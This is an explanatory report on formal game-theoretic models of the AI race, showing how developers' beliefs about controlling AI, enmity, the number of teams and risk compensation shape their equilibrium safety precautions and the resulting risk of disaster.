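# How beliefs about controlling AI shape formal models of the AI race

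## What a race model contains and where beliefs about control enter it

An AI race model is a small mathematical game in which rivals, either companies or states, are building the same powerful technology. Each wants to finish first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger is that the winner loses control of its system and the harm reaches the losers too. Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s, but research in those models endangers nobody. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contrasts them in this respect with its own model of two AI firms. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the first formal model of an AI race that can end in disaster.

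Each racer in these games acts on its own estimate of the probability that the winner will keep control. That estimate is a guess, because the racers have to choose before anybody has built the system.

### Two developers and a safety test

In a simple example, two equally skilled developers each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to run all their safety tests or skip them. Modellers write the level of precautions as *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), so testing means *s* = 1 and skipping means *s* = 0. If both developers decide the same way, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one skips, the one that skips has a three-in-four chance of finishing first.

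In game theory terms, the two developers are players who each choose between testing and skipping. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. In this example, a developer's payoff is 100 if it wins safely, 20 if its rival wins safely, and 0 if control is lost, whichever of them built the system. The gap of 80 between the two safe outcomes is the winner's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues express this advantage as enmity, *e*, on a scale where one's own safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*. Here *e* is 0.8.

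Neither developer knows which outcome will follow, so each compares expected utilities, which are averages of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose both believe that a winner who tested is certain to keep control and that a winner who skipped testing has a 20 per cent chance of losing it. A developer that skips testing while its rival tests has a 75 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control. This contributes 0.75 × 0.8 × 100 = 60 to its expected utility. The rival has a 25 per cent chance of winning and would keep control, which adds 0.25 × 20 = 5. The expected utility of skipping is therefore 65.

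Four such numbers describe the game, because the two developers are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual letters for them: R for the reward of mutual restraint, T for the temptation to defect alone, S for the "sucker" payoff of holding back alone, and P for the punishment when both defect.

| Payoff to one developer | Rival tests | Rival skips |
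|---|---|---|
| It tests | R | S |
| It skips | T | P |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. To find one here, we compare R with T to get a player's best choice if the rival tests, and S with P to get its best choice if the rival skips.

### Three games from one set of payoffs

The table below shows the payoffs when the believed danger is 20 per cent. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

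| Believed danger 20% | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 60, 60 | 37, 65 |
| Developer skips | 65, 37 | 48, 48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs ordered T > R > P > S. A developer expects 65 from skipping and 60 from testing if its rival tests, and 48 from skipping and 37 from testing if its rival skips. Both developers therefore skip and expect 48 each, although each would expect 60 if both tested. A developer's beliefs about its rival don't change this result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defection is better. Skipping remains the better choice even if the rival truthfully promises to test.

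Now let both developers believe that skipping brings a 40 per cent danger, and change nothing else.

| Believed danger 40% | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 60, 60 | 34, 50 |
| Developer skips | 50, 34 | 36, 36 |

The game has become a stag hunt, in which R is the largest payoff and S the smallest. The name comes from Rousseau's passage about hunters who can bring down a stag together or desert each other for a hare. Testing is now the better reply to a rival that tests (60 against 50), while skipping remains the better reply to a rival that skips (36 against 34), so mutual testing and mutual skipping are both Nash equilibria. Both developers prefer mutual testing, but the definition of equilibrium does not determine which of the two they will reach.

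That depends on how much a developer trusts its rival to test, and the trust needed depends on the belief about control. At 40 per cent, a developer does better by testing if it sees at least a one-in-six chance that its rival will test. At 30 per cent, the game is still a stag hunt, but the developer has to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival will test. Game theorists call mutual defection risk-dominant when T + P exceeds R + S, which means that a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to cooperate or defect does better by defecting. Mutual skipping is risk-dominant at 30 per cent but not at 40.

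The difference between these two games is easy to miss in what people say about pausing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Taken at face value, his answer implies that R exceeds T, as in a stag hunt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer such a pause and that it would be better for the world. A player in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same, since everyone in that game also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race.

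At a believed danger of 60 per cent the pull towards racing disappears.

| Believed danger 60% | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 60, 60 | 31, 35 |
| Developer skips | 35, 31 | 24, 24 |

Testing is now the best choice whatever the rival does. If the rival tests, testing yields 60 and skipping it yields 35. If the rival skips testing, the payoffs are 31 and 24. Game theorists call this the harmony game. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, a paper on the evolution of cooperation, gives its conditions as R > T and S > P. Szolnoki and Perc (2019), in *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, note that it is formally not a dilemma, because cooperation always wins. A developer that tests while its rival doesn't still does badly, getting 31 rather than the 60 it would get if both tested, but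 it would do worse if it skipped testing too.

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a believed danger of about 27 per cent, and the stag hunt becomes harmony at about 44 per cent. Published models change in a similar order as believed danger rises, although some never reach harmony. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. They find all three situations, as well as a lopsided one they call Subversion, where the state in front pauses and the state behind races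 to overtake it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find only two games, the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. They assume that a single accelerating country is enough to bring the full catastrophic loss on both. A country that holds back against an accelerating rival therefore gives up some of its chance of winning and gains no safety, so matching the rival is always the better reply, however large the loss. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches nearly the same result by assuming that a side that pauses alone drops out and leaves the race to its rival. In that model, harmony appears only if doom is certain. In the two-developer model above and in Roussel and colleagues' model of states, a careful player may still finish first, and a careful winner averts the disaster.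 Whether holding back alone can ever be rational depends more on what the model assumes a lone cautious player can achieve than on how frightened the players are.

### Belief, fact and the size of the loss

Believed controllability is the probability a racer assigns to the winner's system staying under the winner's control. Actual controllability is the true probability. The three tables show how far the players' expected payoffs can differ from their actual average payoffs when beliefs are wrong. Suppose both developers believe the danger is 20 per cent when it is actually 60 per cent. They play the first game, skip their tests and expect 48 each, but the true average is 24. With accurate beliefs, both would have tested and received 60. The opposite error benefits them. If the danger is 20 per cent but both believe it is 60 per cent, they test and each receives 60, compared with 48 under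 accurate beliefs.

Katja Grace illustrates this gap in *ai as a trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet. She imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each anxious to get one in before its enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. It is clear that the cities are hurrying, but whether hurrying helps them depends on what is inside the horses.

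Racing quickly also doesn't prove that a racer is confident of keeping control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials could think their chances of keeping control were poor and still race because they considered defeat even worse. Inferring a racer's beliefs from its decision to race therefore requires knowing its payoffs too.

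The size of the loss if control fails is one of those payoffs, and modellers differ over whether to give it its own symbol. Roussel and colleagues write *C* for the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1, and allow *C* to exceed 1. They hold the chance of disaster under racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. A racing winner in their model therefore expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is 0.70 when *C* is 1. The cost and probability of disaster are not interchangeable, even for a player who cares only about averages. Doubling the cost lowers the expected payoff to 0.55, whereas doubling the probability lowers it to 0.40, because a more likely disaster also leaves less chance of enjoying the prize.

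Abraham and colleagues use a single term, *c*, for the whole catastrophic cost of acceleration, including misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control. A winner that accelerated receives *A* − *c*, where *A* is the value of arriving first. *A* is the same whether or not the winner was careful, so the model leaves out the possibility that cutting corners might forfeit the prize. They also assume that both countries share the same perceptions, which rules out disagreement about control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a separate probability of doom, alongside the value of winning and the chance of winning, but this probability also covers war and misuse, so both it and *c* are broader than believed controllability.

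A racer can also doubt that anybody will build the system. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion in a way that separates this doubt from doubt about control. Adherents of what they call the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree that superintelligence is coming soon, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and military order, so they see no decisive prize, and the question of who controls it hardly comes up.

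Race models handle doubt about whether superintelligence is possible poorly. In the one-shot game of Abraham and colleagues, exactly one country always succeeds. Roussel and colleagues include a variable, σ, for this uncertainty, but in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so somebody builds the system whatever the value of σ. The variable instead changes how reliably a lead in capability turns into victory.

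### Three forms of the belief

Even in the narrow sense, how controllable a racer believes AI to be depends on how careful the winner has been, and a racer can be optimistic about one part of controllability and pessimistic about another.

The control ceiling, *q*, is the highest probability of control that a racer believes it could reach with full precautions. A laboratory director who thinks the system would still have a 30 per cent chance of escaping after years of testing has a ceiling of 0.7.

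The danger of cutting corners, *a*, is the believed probability that dropping all precautions would lead to loss of control over a system that full precautions would make safe. A director who completely trusts a fully tested system but sees a 40 per cent chance of disaster in an untested one has an *a* of 0.4 and is playing the stag hunt described above.

In the remaining form, a racer believes that it and its rival have different chances of keeping control of their AI. For example, an official might give the home country's laboratories a 90 per cent chance of keeping control and the rival's only 60 per cent.

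A winner with precautions *s* keeps control with probability *q* × *s* if the belief sets a ceiling on the chance of control, and with probability 1 − *a*(1 − *s*) if the belief is about how dangerous it is to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues set both *q* and *a* to 1, so the chance of control is *s*, and they assume every team holds the same view.

Across the three tables, only *a* changes, the developers agree, and a disaster has a value of zero. Under those conditions, greater confidence in control moves the players steadily towards racing. It is less clear whether it would still do so if confidence meant a higher ceiling, which improves the prospects of careful and careless developers alike, or if each developer trusted only itself.

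The other open question is whether believed controllability is the parameter that matters most in an AI race, or whether the winner's advantage, the gap in skill and what the racers know about each other matter more. Roussel and colleagues treat how bad losing control would be as the main factor and leave differences of belief to future work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and finds that a catastrophe common to both racers cancels out of the conditions that make them indifferent between their options. In other models, however, a modest change in the believed danger changes which game the racers are playing.

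## The first formal model and why a shared ceiling on control drops out

In the two-developer example, a developer could run all or none of its safety tests. The game that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013 allows any number of teams, and each can choose any level of precautions between none and full. Modellers still build on it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites it as showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

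### The rules of the game

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a single number for its skill and resources, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ. Each team also chooses a level of precautions, *s*. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

Subtracting precautions from capability puts both in the same unit, which is the head start a team gains by going from full precautions to none. μ therefore measures the weight of capability. If μ is 1, the most capable team possible, taking full precautions, only ties with the least capable team taking none. If μ is 5, capability decides most races, and dropping precautions helps a team little.

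The winner keeps control with probability *s*, which depends only on its own level of precautions. The payoffs follow the enmity scale: 1 for a safe win, 1 − *e* for a rival's safe win, and 0 for a disaster.

These payoffs give a team a selfish reason to take some precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that Bostrom's informal description of the race makes precautions sound like a pure cost. If they were, nobody would take any, even without a rival. In the formal game, a winner that took no precautions is certain to lose control and receives nothing, so a team will often accept a lower chance of winning for a more valuable prize.

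### Finding the equilibrium

In the simplest version of the game, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues (2013) defend this assumption on the grounds that organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, treat it as a lower bound on what states would know in reality. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for better-informed teams, and find that the race is safest when no team knows any capability.

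The teams are alike and know nothing that would set them apart, so we can look for one level of precautions that is best for each team when all the others choose it too. When every team chooses that level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. We can find this level by considering what happens if one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut changes who wins only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. Every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, so the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. The cut then replaces a rival's victory, worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the team on average, with the team's own, worth *s*. The difference is *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × *se*/μ.

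But the team would have won without the cut with probability 1/*n*. In that case, the cut lowers its chance of keeping control by ε and has no benefit. The expected loss is ε × 1/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. Otherwise the risk is 1 − μ/(*en*).

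If two teams have an enmity of 1, meaning that each considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and μ is 1, both choose *s* = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has a 50 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 per cent chance of keeping control. Neither team can increase its payoff by changing only its own precautions. A team that cut them to 0.4 would win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.238. Raising them to 0.6 would reduce its chance of winning to 40.5 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.243.

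If both teams had taken full precautions, each would still have won half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. By racing, they lose half the value of the prize without changing their chances of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point in small steps, each answering the other's cuts in precautions with a further cut. With the same numbers, the best reply to a rival that takes full precautions is a precaution level of about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, the best reply to 0.70 is 0.62, and the levels keep falling towards 0.5.

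### Teams, enmity and capability

The table starts from this example and changes one parameter at a time.

| Case | *n* | *e* | μ | Precautions | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Three teams | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Five teams | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Slightly lower enmity | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Half the enmity | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
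| Capability matters less | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Capability matters more | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Capability matters twice as much | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose by cutting precautions. In a field of five, a team has only one chance in five of winning, so it is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. Its gain from cutting precautions, *se*/μ, doesn't depend on the number of teams, *n*. Gan finds something similar in a model where a catastrophe can start at any laboratory, not only the winner's. Each laboratory considers only its own share of the harm its speed may do, so adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same. If each additional laboratory brings its own hazard instead, individual laboratories may slow down, but total risk still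 rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Greater enmity makes a rival's victory worse for a team, which increases the team's gain from winning and the risk it will take to win. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams, *n*. In the formula, enmity and *n* matter only through their product, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are exactly as careful as two teams with an enmity of 1.

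The weight of capability, μ, is harder to change because it depends mostly on the technology. The paper's one suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks adds little speed. As μ approaches zero, almost any cut in precautions is enough to win, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

The model so far assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call that a strong assumption, and in their version for two states, the side with the lower score can win by luck. How often this happens depends on decisiveness, *m*, which is high when a small lead nearly always brings victory. Equilibrium precautions become μ/(2*e*[*F*(μ) − *F*(0)]), capped at 1 as before. The term in square brackets is the probability that a state's capability, after adjustment for both sides' luck, lies between 0 and μ. In a perfectly decisive race it equals 1, and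 the formula reduces to the 2013 result for two teams. If luck lowers it to 0.8, precautions in the starting example rise from 0.5 to 0.625, because cutting safety gives a less reliable advantage.

### What the authors left out

Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, as beyond the scope of the paper. They also assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and they solve directly for the equilibrium instead of modelling how the race unfolds. Fudenberg and Koh accordingly class the model as a static game, in which firms decide only once. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues add that their policy advice holds "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

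In comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage doubts that safety and capability trade off in the way Bostrom's version of the race requires. Customers may reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. If so, subtracting all of *s* from the score overstates how much precautions set a team back, and the equilibrium is too pessimistic.

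A more important omission for believed controllability is that the 2013 game has no separate belief about control. Each team sets its own chance of control by choosing *s*, which leaves no room for confidence or doubt about that chance. The paper lists uncertainty about safety levels and the final outcome among possible refinements but does not model it.

### Adding a shared ceiling

The simplest way to add a belief about control to the game is to include the control ceiling, *q*. This step is this report's extension and appears in neither version of the paper. The winner's chance of control becomes *q* × *s*, with the same *q* whichever team wins.

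Emery-Xu and colleagues recount an episode from the Manhattan Project that shows what such a ceiling might represent. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed this was improbable, but Teller and others kept worrying until after the first test. If the physics allowed a bomb to ignite the air, a German bomb would have done so just as surely as an American one, and better laboratory discipline would not have helped either side.

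Let *p* be a team's chance of winning, *s* its own precautions and *s*′ its rivals' precautions. Its expected payoff is

*p* × *qs* + (1 − *p*) × *qs*′(1 − *e*) = *q* × [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*s*′(1 − *e*)].

The expression in square brackets is the team's expected payoff in the original game. Multiplying it by any *q* above zero doesn't change which choice makes it largest. The earlier calculation gives the same result. The gain from a small cut in precautions falls from *se*/μ to *qse*/μ, because winning is worth less when it may well end in disaster. The loss from the cut falls from 1/*n* to *q*/*n*, because precautions that often fail are less worth keeping. Both shrink in the same proportion, so they still balance at *s* = μ/(*en*).

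| Ceiling *q* | Precautions | Risk of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 65% | 0.175 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.025 |

In the model, teams that expect to lose control 19 times out of 20 even with full precautions are exactly as careful as teams that think full precautions would make them completely safe. They are much more pessimistic about the outcome, but they couldn't improve their own prospects by acting differently.

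The cancellation requires only that *q* multiply the whole expected payoff. It therefore also holds when teams know each other's capabilities, for the two developers with their safety tests, and in the less decisive races of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where the highest score doesn't always win. At a believed danger of 20 per cent, a shared ceiling of 0.7 reduces the two developers' payoffs from 65, 60, 48 and 37 to 45.5, 42, 33.6 and 25.9. Their order doesn't change, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

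A mistaken belief about the ceiling therefore does not add to the risk. If the teams believe that *q* is 1 when it is really 0.7, the risk is 65 per cent, the same as if they had known the true value. Correcting their belief would not make them safer. Lower enmity, fewer teams or a greater weight of capability would still raise precautions, but even full precautions would leave a risk of 30 per cent.

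*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) contains a result with the same algebra. Firms in the 2013 game promise to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. The promise reduces the value of the prize by a factor common to winner and losers, and Bova and colleagues note that this common factor doesn't affect the firms' best choices. The promise does change the firms' behaviour by narrowing the gap between winning and losing, because the losers also value some of the good causes that the money supports.

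Suppose that enmity is 1, the winner gives away half its profits, and every firm values the donated half at 60 per cent of what it would be worth in its own hands. A safe winner then receives 0.8 and a loser 0.3. Dividing both by 0.8 gives 1 and 0.375, which are the payoffs of the original game with an enmity of 0.625. In the uninformed race between two teams with μ equal to 1, precautions would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, entirely because of the narrower gap between winning and losing.

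Doubt about whether the technology will ever arrive drops out for a similar reason. Bova and colleagues find that if firms benefit from joining such a scheme, they do so however remote they think the windfall is.

### What the cancellation depends on

Teams in this game can choose how carefully to build, but not whether to build. Suppose that the two teams in the table could agree to call off the race and that each valued the agreement at 0.2. They would prefer to race if the ceiling were 1, since racing is then worth 0.25, and to stop if it were 0.7, since racing is then worth 0.175. The value of stopping doesn't depend on *q*, so their belief about *q* now affects their choice. This would not happen if a team could only withdraw alone, because it would still be affected by whatever its rival built, and its payoff would still be a multiple of *q*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms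 can pause and resume whenever they like, and they keep earning profits until a disaster ends them, so they stand to lose ongoing profits as well as a future prize.

The ceiling drops out even if the payoff for a disaster is not zero. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a disaster is worth −*C* to both states and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If we put these payoffs into the 2013 game with a ceiling *q*, a team's own victory is worth *qs*(1 + *C*) − *C* on average and a rival's victory is worth *qs*′(1 − *W* + *C*) − *C*. The final −*C* is the same whoever wins, so no choice can affect it. The remaining terms are all multiples of *q*, so the ceiling drops out as before.

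Unlike the shared ceiling on control, the size of the loss from a disaster still affects precautions. These payoffs lead to the same precautions as the original game with an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*). With two teams, μ = 1 and *W* = 1, precautions are 0.5 if *C* is zero and full if *C* is 1. Teams in this game can therefore change their precautions when they learn that a disaster would be worse than they thought, but not when they learn that even the most careful winner is less likely to avoid one. The size of the loss can cancel out in other models, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the racers choose when to deploy.

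The cancellation requires a disaster to be equally bad for a team whoever causes it. Bova and colleagues point out that the 2013 payoffs imply this, and that the disaster need not be extinction. It could be an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would deny every firm the prize. But a state might expect to come through a disaster abroad better than one at home. If a rival's disaster is worth *d* to a team and its own is worth 0, equilibrium precautions in the uninformed game become (μ/*n* + *d*/*q*)/(*e* + *d*), up to a maximum of 1, so the ceiling *q* no longer cancels. With two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, precautions are 0.67 when the ceiling is 1 and 0.78 when it is 0.5. Pessimism about control makes these teams more careful because it makes losing the race relatively less bad.

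For the ceiling to drop out, each team must also believe that it is the same for every possible winner, though the teams don't have to agree on its value. If one thinks that nobody could do better than 90 per cent and the other that nobody could do better than 30 per cent, each has a common factor in its own payoffs, and both still choose 0.5. But if an official trusts the home laboratories more than the rival's, the two victories have different factors, and no single *q* can be factored out.

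Finally, the ceiling has to weaken every level of precautions in the same proportion. Suppose instead that precautions work as in the original game up to a level *q* and add nothing beyond it, so that the chance of control is the smaller of *s* and *q*. In the starting example, a limit of 0.7 would make no difference, since the teams stop at 0.5, but a limit of 0.3 would lower their precautions to 0.3. A belief about the danger of cutting corners also breaks the proportion, because it changes the prospects of a careless winner but not those of a fully careful one.

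## When believing the technology is safer leads to more risk

The danger of cutting corners, *a*, changes how careful the teams in the 2013 game are, whereas a shared ceiling on control does not. Over part of *a*'s range, a safer technology makes disaster more likely, even if the teams are right about how safe it is.

### Precautions when only carelessness is dangerous

This report extends the version of Armstrong and colleagues' game in which no team knows any capability. In the extension, the winner keeps control with probability 1 − *a*(1 − *s*) instead of *s*.

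The equilibrium again comes from weighing a tiny cut in precautions, ε. With the new chance of control, the expected gain from the cut is ε × *e*[1 − *a*(1 − *s*)]/μ. The expected loss is ε × *a*/*n*, because the cut now lowers a winner's chance of control by *a*ε instead of ε. Setting the two equal gives

1 − *a*(1 − *s*) = *a*μ/(*en*), and therefore *s* = 1 − 1/*a* + μ/(*en*).

The teams take no precautions if the formula gives a number below 0, and full precautions if it gives a number above 1. When *a* is 1, the formula reduces to the original μ/(*en*).

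The table uses two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1. The last column shows what the risk would be if the teams kept their precautions at 0.50 as the technology became safer.

| Danger of cutting corners, *a* | Precautions | Risk of disaster | Risk with precautions kept at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% |
| 2/3 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
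| 0.3 | 0 | 30% | 15% |

Economists call it risk compensation when people take fewer precautions because they believe the technology is safer. Here it more than cancels the improvement at first. When *a* falls from 1 to 0.8, a cut in precautions does a fifth less harm, so both teams start cutting. They keep cutting until a victory is also worth a fifth less, because the gain from winning more often then no longer exceeds the harm. The winner's chance of control therefore falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

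At *a* = 2/3 the teams have dropped all their precautions. Below that the risk equals *a*, so any further reduction in *a* lowers the risk by the same amount. But the risk doesn't return to its original 50 per cent until *a* is 0.5, so research that halved the danger of an untested system would leave this race exactly as dangerous as before.

Less hostile teams have more to lose. With an enmity of 0.4, they take full precautions when *a* is 1 and run no risk. They start cutting precautions once *a* drops below 0.8, and the risk climbs to 44 per cent before it starts to fall. From then on the risk equals *a*, so it returns to zero only if the technology is safe even without precautions.

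### Confidence without a safer technology

In the table, the technology is as safe as the teams think. If they are overconfident instead, they drop their precautions even though the technology is no safer.

Suppose both teams believe that *a* is 0.7 when it is really 1. They choose precautions of about 0.07 and expect a 65 per cent risk of disaster, but the true risk is about 93 per cent. With accurate beliefs they would have chosen 0.5 and faced a 50 per cent risk. The mistake reduces each team's average payoff from 0.25 to about 0.04, whereas a mistake about a shared ceiling would not have reduced it.

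The opposite mistake lowers the risk. If *a* is really 0.7 and both teams believe it is 1, they keep their precautions at 0.5 and the risk is 35 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if they knew the true value.

One overconfident team is enough to make the race more dangerous. Suppose one team believes *a* is 0.7, the other correctly believes it is 1, and each knows what the other thinks. The overconfident team chooses 0.30 and wins 63 per cent of the time. Its better-informed rival drops from 0.50 to 0.43 to stay competitive, and the overall risk is 65 per cent.

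Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a similar disagreement between two developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. One developer knows how much safety its spending buys, and the other overestimates it. They assume that only the winner can cause a disaster and ask which developer an outsider should help with cheaper computing power. Helping the overconfident developer's rival is safer if the overconfident developer thinks safety is trivially easy, but helping the overconfident one can be safer if the two disagree only moderately.

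Jensen and colleagues explain a related result for developers that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A subsidy for the cautious developer pushes the reckless one to take less care over safety to keep up, while a subsidy for the reckless developer eases some of that pressure. They solved the model numerically for many parameter values, so they describe these results as robust observations rather than theorems.

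### States that can wait

Teams in the 2013 game choose their precautions once and then build. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states decide in each period whether to deploy a new technology or wait until they understand it better.

A state's knowledge has three levels, and in each period the state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A state at a lower level can deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version that it understands better if it has one, or hold off. The most capable version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version gets the first attempt. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster.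 These are the payoffs on the enmity scale shifted down by one.

In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at the second level and the laggard is at the first. The states' actions depend on how dangerous it is to deploy the most capable version available to them. Stafford and colleagues give the approximate thresholds in the table, and the overall risks come from solving their model at the same parameter values.

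| Danger of the most capable version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy it at once | 16% when the danger is 15% |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most capable one if the laggard catches up | 10% when the danger is 19% |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and deploy weaker versions if the laggard catches up | 4% |

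An advance that reduced the danger from 25 to 15 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk from 4 to 16 per cent. If the danger stayed at 25 per cent and the states only believed that it had fallen to 15, the overall risk would be 27 per cent.

A safer technology lowers the risk if the states don't change their behaviour. But if they have been holding back, a small improvement in safety can lead them to deploy something they had considered too dangerous. When one state deploys a more capable version, the other also comes under pressure to take greater risks.

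Stafford and colleagues prove that the reversal can occur when no state is ahead, provided the weaker version is fairly safe and that version's chance of ending the contest is intermediate. Their numerical results suggest it can also occur when one state is ahead. These results describe the best case, because when the game has several equilibria, the researchers always select the one with the lowest risk.

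A safety advance is sure to reduce the risk only if the states are already deploying their most capable versions at every stage. That is more likely when enmity is high, because hostile states will accept the risk of using a more dangerous technology. Safety research is therefore less likely to increase the risk between very hostile states, although their race is at least as dangerous overall as one between less hostile states. The extension of the 2013 game has the same pattern, with the risk eventually falling below its starting level at an enmity of 1 but never at 0.4.

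The laggard's decision depends on enmity and on how much it can achieve with inferior technology. Stafford and colleagues multiply enmity by the probability that an attempt with the less capable version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. If the product is no more than twice the risk of cautious deployment, neither state deploys until one has mastered the technology. For example, if cautious deployment carries a 1 per cent risk and an attempt with the less capable version ends the race one time in five, the condition holds when enmity is 0.1 or less.

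If the product is larger but still below a second threshold, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. Above that threshold, the laggard gambles immediately. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the former laggard can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. The proof of this pattern assumes that cautious deployment is quite safe, that the most capable version has an intermediate risk, and that states learn either very slowly or very quickly.

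Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with an American weapons programme, whereas Russia might. A laggard willing to take risks can also make the leader deploy sooner, because winning the race removes the risk that the laggard will cause a disaster. Both main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, and when more than two states compete.

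### When cheaper safety lowers the total risk

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled a similar trade-off for companies in a 2022 working paper. The research group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive tool. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the tool with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

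Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how a safety breakthrough could increase risk. The breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets companies build more powerful systems at the level of risk they used to accept. Competition can push them to use the whole improvement to increase performance.

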